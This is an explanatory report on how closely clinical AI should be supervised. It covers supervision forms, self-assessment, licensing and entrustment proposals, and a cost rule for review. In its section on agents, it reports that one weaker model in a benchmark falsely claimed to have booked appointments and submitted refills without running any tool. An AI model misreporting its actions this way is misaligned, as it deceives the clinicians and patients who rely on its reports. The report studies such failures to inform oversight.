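# How much human supervision clinical AI needs, judged by its reliability and self-assessment

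## What clinical AI supervision is and what it depends on

Clinical AI is software that takes over part of the work of a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Some systems mark suspicious spots on a scan, some answer clinicians' questions about doses, some talk to patients directly, and in a few places some renew prescriptions. Supervision is any arrangement in which a human checks the system's work or can correct or stop it. A radiologist who confirms every finding before it enters the report is supervising. So is a doctor who reads fifty of last month's automatic renewals, though this takes much less time and catches far fewer errors.

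How much supervision a system needs depends on how often and how badly it goes wrong, and on whether anyone, including the system itself, can identify the doubtful cases in advance. It also depends on whether the human check works, which is easy to take for granted.

### Kinds of clinical AI

Many clinical AI systems are narrow, meaning they take one type of input and give one type of output. For example, one program only looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and another only draws boxes around polyps in colonoscopy video. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations between September 1995 and June 2026 on the list of AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes. Radiology made up 76% of them. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to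 335 in 2025. An authorisation permits a device to be sold but doesn't show that hospitals use it. About a quarter of the authorisations are for imaging machines, such as scanners, that have AI built in. A narrow system is comparatively easy to test, since a tester can collect a few thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and count the errors.

A language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in free text, has no such boundary. The model that explains a cholesterol result will also answer questions about chemotherapy doses or a newborn's rash, whether or not anyone has tested it on those topics, so nobody can list in advance everything a supervisor may have to check.

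An agent is a language model that uses tools to act, such as by searching the patient's record, ordering tests or prescribing. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, inside a realistic electronic record system. A task took 27 tool calls on average. The best model in that May 2026 comparison, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single run, and the failures were spread across finding data, reasoning about it and carrying out the action.

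An AI that takes actions can also make errors that one that only gives advice cannot. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with patients, the most common shortcoming in completing tasks was doing what the patient asked but getting a detail wrong. One weaker model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often reported that it had booked appointments or submitted refills when it had not run any tool. The strongest models never did this. A clinician who reads only the agent's closing message will miss both kinds of error, so supervising an agent requires someone to check what it did.

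Products can combine different kinds of AI. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes an FDA-cleared insulin app in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose, under a plan from the patient's own doctor. The narrow dosing algorithm can do the most harm, so the label "language model product" is a poor guide to how closely the app needs to be supervised.

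### Forms of supervision

The forms run from tight to loose as follows.

| Form | What a clinician sees | What becomes of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Every output, before it affects the patient | The clinician can stop it |
| Review of every decision after action | Every decision, hours or days later | It reaches the patient; the clinician may be able to reverse it |
| Sampled review | A fraction of decisions, later | Most single errors pass unseen; a high error rate shows up in time |
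| Escalation only | Cases that the system, a pharmacist or the patient hands over | It stands unless someone raises the alarm |
| None | Nothing | It stands |

Every form below the top row is autonomous operation, meaning that in a defined set of cases the AI's output takes effect without a clinician approving it first. Hospitals can combine the forms or move from one to another. For example, Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is meant to use the top three in order, with escalation available throughout, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

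Reviewing a clinical AI's decisions after it has acted helps only to the extent that those decisions can be reversed. If a doctor discovers the next morning that the AI wrongly renewed a blood pressure prescription, she can phone the patient, and one day's tablets will usually have done little harm. If the AI wrongly ordered an injection, the patient may already have received the full dose by then, and it can't be withdrawn.

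Sampled review protects future patients more than present ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, 10 of them wrong, and a doctor reads a random 50. The sample has a roughly 60% chance of containing none of the errors. Over a year the doctor will get some idea of the error rate, but nearly all the patients will have gone without a check.

Review before action is often the safe choice, but it can become a formality. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer interrogates the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off. Its literature survey finds repeated warnings that review turns into sign-off when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough. A hospital that requires review before action, the tightest form of supervision, can therefore end up with something close to the loosest.

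Much of the literature uses other labels, chiefly "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but uses them inconsistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) applies "on the loop" to the supervision of low-risk systems, while *LAAF* uses it for watching a system's overall behaviour instead of each output. A hospital can't tell from either usage how many decisions a clinician has to read, or when.

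### What people settle beforehand and what they leave to the moment

Before deployment, someone has to decide which tasks the system will do, for which patients, and under which form of supervision. During deployment, each case requires a different decision about whether to send it to a human. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls supervision "anticipatory" when humans set the permitted actions in advance and "asynchronous" when they periodically review logs and audits. Neither form of supervision identifies doubtful cases while the patient is waiting.

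The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets some limits on the Utah pilot in advance, including a fixed list of drugs and a ban on controlled substances. It also requires the running system to hand over any case with conflicting information.

The two decisions need different evidence. To choose which tasks and patients the system handles, a hospital needs error rates, broken down as finely as the data allow. Error rates help little with a single case, because a 95% success rate doesn't show which patients are in the other 5%. That decision requires some signal of whether the system is wrong about the particular patient. Where the signal is poor, the hospital can still protect patients by limiting the system to fewer tasks and patients, but this sends many easy cases to doctors.

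### Knowledge coverage, clinical competence and self-assessment

Three properties of the system bear on these decisions. Knowledge coverage is the share of the conditions, treatments, populations and guidelines in its intended use that the system has correct knowledge of. Clinical competence is how well it handles whole cases: gathering information, reasoning, choosing actions and avoiding harm. Self-assessment is its ability to signal, case by case, how likely it is to be wrong or that it lacks what it needs to answer. (Part of self-assessment is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy.)

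A clinical AI model's reliability does not always match its self-assessment. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* points out that a model may pass examination questions and still fail on local protocols or incomplete information. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* calls for evaluating models' medical knowledge separately from how well they express uncertainty, because research has found that they express high confidence whether or not they are right.

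Prescription renewal is a good example because it requires clinical judgment, even though it looks like clerical work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), objecting to the state's pilot, wrote that each refill requires reassessing the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, can impair the kidneys and raise potassium to dangerous levels, so doctors periodically order a blood test.

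A system may know the drug and the guideline, and judge complete records as well as a good doctor would, yet approve a renewal with its usual confidence without noticing that the patient's latest potassium test is missing. It has coverage and competence but lacks self-assessment. This could also count as a failure of competence, since gathering information is part of handling a case, and the border between the two is blurry. Asking for the result is part of competence, while self-assessment includes recognising that there is no basis for a decision if no result comes.

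Another system has the medical facts and reliable confidence estimates, but is bad at connecting the details of a case. When a patient mentions dizziness and, several answers later, a new potassium supplement, the system fails to link them. Its confidence does fall when a history gets complicated, so it passes the patient to a doctor. Nobody is harmed, but the doctor ends up doing most of the work that the hospital bought the system to do.

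Or the gap may be in coverage. The system handles cases well and flags the ones it is unsure about, but it has no information about pregnancy, when lisinopril can injure the fetus. It therefore hands over every pregnant patient, and they wait longer than everyone else. This works only because the information is missing. If the system had wrong information, say from an outdated guideline, it might well be as confident in it as in correct information.

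So self-assessment largely determines whether gaps in the other two properties reach the patient, and the looser forms of supervision depend on it most. Escalation-only supervision depends on it almost entirely, with patients and pharmacists as a backstop. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested older models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found the best of them overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models more so. Those models are now well behind the best, so the finding is better evidence that the properties can diverge than of how far they diverge today.

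### Why average accuracy cannot settle the matter

How much supervision a clinical AI system needs depends on which errors it makes and which patients they affect, as well as on its overall accuracy. Suppose two prescription renewal systems each get 980 of 1,000 requests right. One wrongly refuses 20 renewals of hay fever tablets, which annoys the patients. The other wrongly approves 20 renewals of a blood pressure drug for patients with failing kidneys. If there were 40 such patients among the 1,000, it was wrong about half of them. The second system needs closer supervision, even though both are 98% accurate.

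The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 includes harm in its account of risk. According to Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), risk rises as software moves from informing people to acting by itself, and as the consequences of relying on a wrong output grow. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that a system of acceptable average quality can be dangerous if its most critical errors cluster in high-risk cases. They give no data to support this, and some of them work for a health company, but the argument seems sound.

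There is some evidence that errors cluster, at least by task. *ART* (2026) tested agents in a record system on 200 tasks in each of three categories. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, scored 100% at looking up a value, 28% at calculations over 24-hour windows and 32% at tasks that depended on a threshold or condition. Its average of 53% is not close to any of the three scores. These results don't by themselves show that errors cluster by patient, but a patient whose treatment depends on whether a laboratory value has crossed a threshold would be exposed to far more of these errors than one who only needs a result looked up.

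An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task. Liu and colleagues report in *PhysicianBench* that the best agent's success rate fell from 46% to 28% when it had to succeed in all three runs of a task. If the agent had a 46% chance of success on every run of every task, the stricter rate would have been about 10%. If it had either always succeeded or always failed on a given task, the rate would have stayed at 46%. The agent was evidently dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on others, and a hospital would want to know which tasks were dependable before it stopped checking any of them.

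### How hospitals loosen supervision of doctors in training

Hospitals have long had a version of this problem with trainees, who must treat patients before anyone can be sure that they do it well. They do not solve it with an average mark. Under a widely used approach, supervisors entrust work to a trainee one task at a time. The unit is the "entrustable professional activity", a piece of clinical work, such as managing patients with cataract, that a supervisor can hand over completely once the trainee has shown the competence to do it alone. Ten Cate and Taylor, in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (2020), give five levels:

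1. The trainee may be present and observe.
2. The trainee may do the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee may do it with no supervisor in the room but one quickly available.
4. The trainee may work unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior learners.

A trainee has a separate level for each task rather than one overall level. In their worked example, a trainee is at level 2 for two tasks and level 4 for two others. They also distinguish a one-off decision ("you go assess and admit this patient") from a standing one, which covers all such patients from now on and needs evidence from several sources. This resembles the difference between handing over a single case and setting a system's scope beforehand.

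How much supervision a trainee needs depends on the patient as well as the trainee. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student taking a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor may only need to hear the student's summary afterwards, but would have to reconsider if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. ACGME's *Guide to the Common Program Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of the body that accredits US residency programmes, requires the level of supervision to reflect the resident's training and ability and the patient's complexity and acuity. It recognises direct supervision, indirect supervision with a supervisor immediately available, and review after care. First-year residents must begin with direct supervision.

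The limits of entrustment are a reason for caution about relying on a test score. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a colonoscopy study in which the rule of thumb was 140 supervised procedures before independence, but all the trainees reached a 90% success rate only after 500 procedures. An obstetrics trainee cleared for unsupervised work on complex deliveries in a general hospital may need closer supervision again after moving to a referral centre where every patient is highly complex. Entrustment can also expire if the trainee stops practising the task.

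*Entrustment as Assessment* (Ten Cate, 2016) lists three conditions for trust besides ability: integrity, reliability and humility. Humility includes recognizing one's own limits and being willing to ask for help, so it is the human counterpart of an AI's self-assessment. Supervisors can ask a trainee, "What will you do when you don't know what to do?" The ACGME likewise requires each resident to know the limits of their authority.

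RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering an approach to generative AI devices inspired, at a high level, by how clinicians earn their credentials. For residents, ACGME discourages supervising assignments of only a few days, because a supervisor needs time to get to know a resident's knowledge and skills. What a supervisor learns about a resident still applies the following week, but what they learn about a clinical AI product may not, because the supplier can replace the model inside it with an update.

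## Proposals for tying supervision to demonstrated ability

Since 2020, several groups have proposed loosening the supervision of clinical AI step by step, much as hospitals do with trainees. They disagree about what a system must demonstrate, who judges it, and what happens when its performance declines. Most of the proposals are opinion pieces, surveys or conceptual frameworks. Only one of those below includes an experiment, which was small and involved no patients.

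### Levels borrowed from self-driving cars

In 2020 Bitterman and colleagues adapted the levels of automation used for self-driving cars to medicine. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list the five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who watches for medical events and responds to them, whether a clinician is available as backup, and how narrow the clinical field and patient population are. At conditional automation a clinician stands by to take over, while a fully automated system would work alone in any medical setting.

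A system's level depends on what its developer intends it to do, not on its demonstrated ability. The group's short statement, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, presents the levels as a guide for regulation and clinical evaluation. Bitterman and colleagues wanted developers to test every system on data resembling that of its intended patients, and then in a closely supervised clinical pilot. They also wanted opaque systems to pass safety tests as assistants before anyone evaluated them as autonomous. They set no pass marks. They thought full automation was unlikely to be safe in the near term because each new field and population needs a fresh evaluation.

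*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels, from 0 (no AI) to 4 (no human backup), and illustrates them with an AI that sets drug doses. At level 1, doctors can see the AI's suggestion. At level 2, the AI changes the dose while doctors check continually. At level 3, nobody watches continuously, and the AI alerts a human when its uncertainty is high. Unlike the lower levels, level 3 therefore requires the AI to recognise states in which its output might be inappropriate. The human must also be able to respond soon enough for the task. Festor and colleagues thought level 4 unrealistic with 2021 technology and doubted that it would ever be desirable in medicine.

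Their own project, an AI that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis, shows how hard it can be to demonstrate ability. Doctors do not agree on a correct dose to score it against. A large volume of fluid may improve circulation within minutes and injure the kidneys days later, so a tester who looks only at blood pressure could rate a harmful decision as good.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in matching each level of autonomy to the evidence it needs. Its scale is for language models, and each level adds to the requirements of the one before.

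| Level | What the system may do | What evaluators should measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain medical matters in general terms | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
| L1 | Extract, organise and summarise records and literature | Correct and complete extraction, support from the cited sources, abstention when uncertain |
| L2 | Make recommendations for a particular patient | Consistent reasoning, calibration, abstention, rate of contraindicated or guideline-breaking advice |
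| L3 | Plan actions and prepare them for a clinician's approval | Success on whole tasks, correctness of every tool call, a record that allows an audit |

The scale doesn't specify who decides when a system has enough evidence, or give a rule for moving a system down. It also doesn't extend to autonomous action, since a clinician signs off on everything an L3 agent prepares. Ye and colleagues leave it to future systems to carry out low-risk steps without approval for each one.

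Ye and colleagues rank systems by what their output does, not by how closely anyone checks it. A chatbot that explains MRI scans to patients is at the bottom of their scale, though usually no clinician reads its answers before the patient does. An agent at the top has every order reviewed. A hospital that read the scale as a ranking of supervision would therefore get part of the order backwards.

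Ye and colleagues' most useful argument is that a system that decides 20% of cases with 99% accuracy is preferable to one that decides 80% of cases with 80% accuracy. Out of 1,000 patients, the first system decides 200, gets 2 wrong and sends 800 to clinicians. The second decides 800 and gets 160 wrong, and nobody knows which 160. The first system avoids 158 errors but gives clinicians 600 more cases, or about four per error avoided. That extra work is clearly worthwhile if the errors are wrong chemotherapy doses, but less clearly so if they are clumsy sentences in a leaflet.

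More recent scales have the same basic structure. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) define three levels for medical imaging agents, based on autonomy levels for driving and surgical robots. At the top level, an agent runs a whole workflow and calls a human only for exceptions. They judge that no current system fully reaches this level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* first allows physical action at level 3, where a robot may help place an implant along a path the dentist has approved. The main risk at that level is that the dentist stops paying attention.

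Verdicchio and Perin object to the borrowing itself. Their example is software that looks for malformations of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, on MRI scans. A malformation could go unnoticed because of:

- a faulty scanner
- faulty image-processing software
- the "average brain" that the software uses for comparison
- a geometric model that leaves out the relevant feature
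- an error in the classifier
- a clinician who wrongly overrules a correct result

A scale that includes only a "clinician" and an "AI", and assigns liability to the clinician or the developer, leaves out most of these.

This objection is mainly about blame, and it doesn't show that levels are useless for deciding how much to check. It does suggest that a level earned with one hospital's scanners and software may not carry over to another hospital. Verdicchio and Perin propose that a doctor may rely on the system until there are concrete signs of failure, and must then contradict it. They admit that this only works if the system is reliable in normal use, and that a doctor who doesn't examine the output may never see the signs.

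### Entrustment applied to AI

In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (*Academic Medicine*, March 2025), Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues apply to AI the approach educators use to supervise medical trainees. They propose judging an AI tool one task at a time on three characteristics: ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). Based on these characteristics, educators would use an entrustment scale made for AI to decide how large a role the tool gets.

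The paper considered educational tasks, such as screening applications to medical school and appraising the feedback that teachers give to students, so it is not evidence that entrustment works for AI in patient care. Deciding task by task transfers easily enough to that setting. Benevolence is harder to transfer, because a supervisor infers a trainee's good intentions from months of working together, while a hospital buying software must rely mostly on the supplier's assurances and whatever behaviour it can test.

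Ten Cate, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier listed humility among the conditions for trusting a trainee, but humility is not one of the three characteristics for AI. Integrity might include honesty about uncertainty, though a system can report its confidence faithfully and still be confident when it is wrong.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing generative AI roughly as states license physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who practise under supervision or in collaboration with doctors. They argue that the rules for medical devices suit programs with one narrow task. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, notes that device rules assume a fixed algorithm, a narrow stated use and a single manufacturer, whereas a general model changes often, performs many tasks and may have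 been developed by several companies.

The University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Penn LDI, reproduces the proposal's comparison between human and AI licensing. For an AI system the steps run as follows:

1. The model takes "AI national board examinations", which are technical tests of competencies defined in advance.
2. It works under supervision at an accredited health system. This is its "residency".
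3. The licence sets a scope of practice, meaning which functions the model may perform, for which populations, and with how much autonomy. Guidance for each function tells clinicians how closely to supervise.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of the licensed functions to allow locally. It monitors the results and can withdraw a privilege or switch the model off.
5. Every year the model repeats an updated set of tests, and the licensing board reviews the scores together with measures of clinical performance.
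6. A board handles complaints. It can put the model on probation, demand patches or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke the licence. It also keeps a public database of disciplined models.

Ideally, a new federal board would run this system, while the FDA would still assess products before they reach the market and state medical boards would handle discipline. Liability would depend on the model's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for work done under restricted licences and for high-risk functions, and developers would be liable for lower-risk functions that the model performs more independently.

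The published steps are more specific about how a model loses permissions than about how it gains new ones, and they set no passing scores. Bressman told Medscape that the framework was not a step-by-step guide, according to *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). He thought its most important part was stronger supervision after release, which he did not consider an FDA strength.

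Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a way to license clinical AI in *JAMA* in April 2026. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, a system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision, with clinicians reviewing the cases. After that it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting, for one or two years at a time. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would certify the systems. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost its doctors, where the AI might take histories and recommend next steps but could not prescribe without a clinician.

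The exam would probably exclude few of the leading models. Ye and colleagues observed in 2025 that general and medical language models scored highly on licensing-style questions, and models have improved a great deal since. Most of the screening would therefore happen during the supervised period, where the number of patients matters a lot. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, a board would need around 3,000 cases without a serious error, and reviewers able to notice any that occurred.

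### Rules for promotion and demotion

Renewing a licence every year adjusts supervision slowly. Under two other proposals, the organisation that runs the system would adjust supervision based on the system's daily record.

Zabolotnii and colleagues call their proposal staged autonomy. At the first stage, an AI assistant compares the output of a fixed, rule-based program with the patient's context and flags discrepancies. At the second, it may suggest alternatives and set priorities, and a human reviews its output. At the third, it may act directly in a few well-defined uses, still under supervision. A system moves to the next stage when there is evidence that it behaves stably and safely. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose 16 metrics for judging this, including the share of outputs that reviewers change, the share of escalations that were necessary, and the gap between the system's stated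 confidence and its accuracy.

They leave the threshold values to later research and don't say who would authorise moving a system between stages. Without thresholds, two hospitals could collect all 16 numbers for the same system and put it at different stages. They give no rule for moving a system back down, though they want it re-tested regularly on reference cases, as laboratories re-test measuring instruments.

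Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an explicit rule, though for AI agents in general. (They work for Pheo, a company that develops such a system.) Each skill has its own tier. An agent begins by only observing, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces outputs that a human approves before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The main measure is the correction rate over a window of *N* consecutive outputs:

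ρ = (outputs that a human corrected) / *N*

After the observation stage, a skill can move up a tier when ρ is at or below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If a validated automatic quality score exists, enough of the outputs must also pass it. A human must then authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically when ρ rises above a second threshold or when the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar.

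Suppose the window is 100 outputs, the threshold is 4%, and a human corrects 12, 9, 6 and then 3 outputs in successive windows. The skill now qualifies, because 3 corrections is fewer than the 12 in the first window and below the 4% threshold. A skill that needed exactly one correction in every window would never qualify, because it never improves. This looks like an oversight in the rule that would be easy to fix.

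Complacency is a harder problem because a reviewer who pays less attention makes fewer corrections. If the agent makes 10 errors in every window, an alert reviewer might correct 9 of them, but the same reviewer, skimming some weeks later, might correct only 2. The agent now qualifies for promotion under the rule, although it has not improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend seeded checks, in which someone plants errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. The problem is worse at the top tier, where humans step in only for exceptions. Corrections can then become rare simply because few people are looking, so demotion has to depend on the other signals.

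Their experiment didn't test the promotion rule, so it gives no evidence about whether skills that pass the rule are safe to leave unsupervised. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition from one body of professional material, with a second language model as the judge. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score was 0.930 out of 1, and a change of method raised it to 0.957. This is some evidence that such a system can detect and repair a drop in quality, at least as another model scores it.

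### How far the comparison with trainees holds

Medical exams test only a small part of what a doctor does, but they are still informative because people's abilities tend to go together. A candidate who can work out the right diuretic dose will almost certainly notice that a note in the file belongs to a different patient, so examiners don't test for it. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that nobody has justified the same inference for AI models, which may do well on a benchmark and badly on a task outside it. They cite a study in which GPT-4, now a very old model, passed Japan's medical licensing exams, but language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. The questions may also have been in the training data. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist whom Medscape interviewed about the licensing proposal, calls AI's uneven performance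 a "fragile frontier" and wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board exams.

Sun and colleagues think better tests could predict performance on new tasks. They cite an analysis in which three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained 82% of the variation in language models' scores on 27 tasks. If abilities cluster like this, an examiner could measure the factors and infer performance on other tasks. But the figure describes differences between models across broad tasks, so a model that ranks high on all three factors could still mishandle a specific group, such as patients on dialysis. The proposed residency answers the objection better because it involves observing clinical work directly, though only with the kinds of patients who turn up.

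The second difference is that a supplier's update can change a model overnight. With annual retesting, a bad update released the day after the test could go unexamined for nearly a year. The obvious remedy is to attach the licence to a version and repeat the tests whenever the version changes. Retesting is much more practical for software than for people, since a model can complete thousands of test cases in a day and doesn't retain them unless someone trains it on them. The supervised period is much slower to repeat, and a board would have to decide which updates are big enough to require a new one.

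Supervision also has to account for scale. If a doctor wrongly believes that a certain drug is safe in kidney failure, she may harm some of her own patients before a pharmacist notices. A model with the same gap, running in 400 clinics, gives the same bad advice in all of them, and a second copy of the model is a poor check because it is likely to make the same mistake. However, one confirmed error reveals the fault everywhere, and one patch may correct it, while doctors have to be retrained individually. Bressman and colleagues' public database and mandatory patches would make use of this. Suspension, a board's strongest penalty, takes the system away from every clinic on the same day, including rural ones with no doctor to take over, so a board might well hesitate to use it.

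In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial that accompanied the licensing proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) are more sympathetic to the comparison. They call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and point out that generative models can err much as people do, through gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement. They also like that licensing allows continuous evaluation. Their reservations are practical: a central regulator would still have to assess potential harms before deployment, liability remains "a thorny question", and it is unclear whether boards could acquire the necessary expertise. None of these points addresses scale, though errors that look alike in a single patient's record may need very different supervision if one of them is occurring in 400 clinics.

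Supervising a trainee also makes sense partly because the supervisor is usually better at the job. Emanuel, who co-wrote the April licensing proposal, argued with other colleagues in *JAMA* in August 2026 that this may stop being true of AI. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that they expect keeping humans in the loop will probably make care worse as AI improves. If an AI is right in 9,990 of 10,000 cases, a doctor who catches all 10 errors but wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions adds about 100 errors. Whether supervision makes care worse therefore depends on how often doctors wrongly overrule the AI and how accurate the AI really is. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the underlying studies did not involve real-world medicine and that the claim remains unproven. Two of Emanuel's co-authors also have large interests in AI companies. Vinod Khosla was an early investor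 in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

### Which proposals count self-assessment

The proposals differ sharply on whether a system has to recognise when it may be wrong.

| Proposal | Role of self-assessment |
|---|---|
| Bitterman and colleagues | Does not affect the level |
| Festor and colleagues | Required at level 3 |
| Ye and colleagues | Abstention measured from L1, calibration from L2 |
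| Gin and colleagues | Not one of the three characteristics; integrity might cover part of it |
| Bressman and colleagues | Not among the listed requirements |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | The system must hand over serious or out-of-scope cases, but Bergman describes no separate test of this |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Calibration error is one of 16 metrics, with no threshold |
| Weber and Taneja | High uncertainty triggers demotion; promotion does not require good self-assessment |

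The omission matters most in the licensing proposals, because they would legally permit a system to work with less supervision. On an ordinary exam, a model that is sure of its wrong answers scores the same as one that flags them as doubtful. In Bergman's rural clinic, that difference could decide whether a patient with unusual heart attack symptoms sees a doctor.

A hospital could also identify doubtful cases without relying on the system's own confidence. Sun and colleagues suggest that evaluators use a system's test results to predict where it will succeed. The hospital would accept its output where success is clear, reject it where failure is likely, and send borderline cases to a clinician. This approach depends on how accurate the predictions are. For now, Sun and colleagues want health professionals to verify every output.

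Testing self-assessment during the AI residency would add little work, because clinicians are already supposed to review the cases and could also record whether the system had flagged each one as doubtful. Suppose two systems each make 20 errors in 1,000 cases and each flag 100 cases, but the first system's flags include 18 of its errors and the second's include only 2. The systems are equally accurate and give clinicians the same number of flagged cases to review. If clinicians read only those cases and correct every error in them, 2 errors get through with the first system and 18 with the second.

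## When checking an AI's decision is worth the cost

A clinician who checks an AI's decision spends time on it, misses some errors and occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one. The check is worth having only if it prevents more harm than all this costs. That depends on five quantities:

- *e*, the chance that the AI is wrong
- *H*, the harm that an error does
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches an error and corrects it
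- *f*, the chance that the reviewer turns a right answer wrong
- *R*, the cost of the review

*H* and *R* must be in the same unit, such as dollars. Putting a price on a patient's injury is uncomfortable, but a hospital already does this implicitly when it decides how many pharmacists to employ.

### The rule

If nobody reviews a decision, its expected cost is *e·H*. If somebody does, the hospital pays *R* every time. It also pays *H* whenever the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, which has probability (1 − *d*)·*e*, or the AI is right and the reviewer spoils the answer, which has probability *f*·(1 − *e*). Review is cheaper when

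d·e·H > R + f·(1 − e)·H

The left side is the harm that reviewers prevent. The right side is the price of their time plus the harm they add. Solving for *e* gives the error rate above which review pays:

break-even e = (R/H + f) / (d + f)

Take some invented figures: an error costs 1,000, a review costs 5, reviewers catch 60% of errors and they spoil 0.5% of right answers. The break-even error rate is then 0.010/0.605, or about 1.7%. (Real catch rates vary a lot, as experiments with clinicians show.)

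Even when review costs nothing (*R* = 0), it has a break-even error rate of *f*/(*d* + *f*), here about 0.8%. Below that rate, reviewers do more harm than good, which Emanuel and his colleagues expect to happen as AI improves. Higher stakes don't change this break-even rate, because in this formula a spoiled answer does as much harm as a missed error. In practice the two harms often differ, as they do for wrongly refused and wrongly approved prescriptions. If the harm from a spoiled answer is 100 instead of 1,000, the break-even rate in the example falls from 1.7% to 0.9%.

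### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and declining *c*. If the system's most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so the system should decline whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it should answer when *p* is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine whether *p* is above this threshold, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

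Chow's rule is the cost rule with a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0). The break-even error rate is then *R*/*H*, or 0.5% in the example. A hospital that used this figure with fallible reviewers would waste money and harm some patients by reviewing cases with an error rate between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The rule also needs true probabilities. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that the rule is no longer appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as every real system does. A hospital therefore can't just apply the formula to a displayed confidence of 99%. The developer should instead set the threshold from the system's measured rates of right and wrong answers.

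Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to handing a case to a human, however good the human is at that kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass on a case by accounting for the human's errors as well as its own. The paper proved that rejection, as in Chow's rule, is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every case. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

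*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally serious, the optimal policy is to defer to the expert whenever the AI's chance of being wrong on the case is at least as high as the expert's. This is the cost rule with the review cost *R* set to zero. A reviewer ends up wrong with probability (1 − *d*)·*e* + *f*·(1 − *e*), which is below *e* exactly when *d·e* exceeds *f*·(1 − *e*). The paper also allows a cost for each query, which corresponds to *R*.

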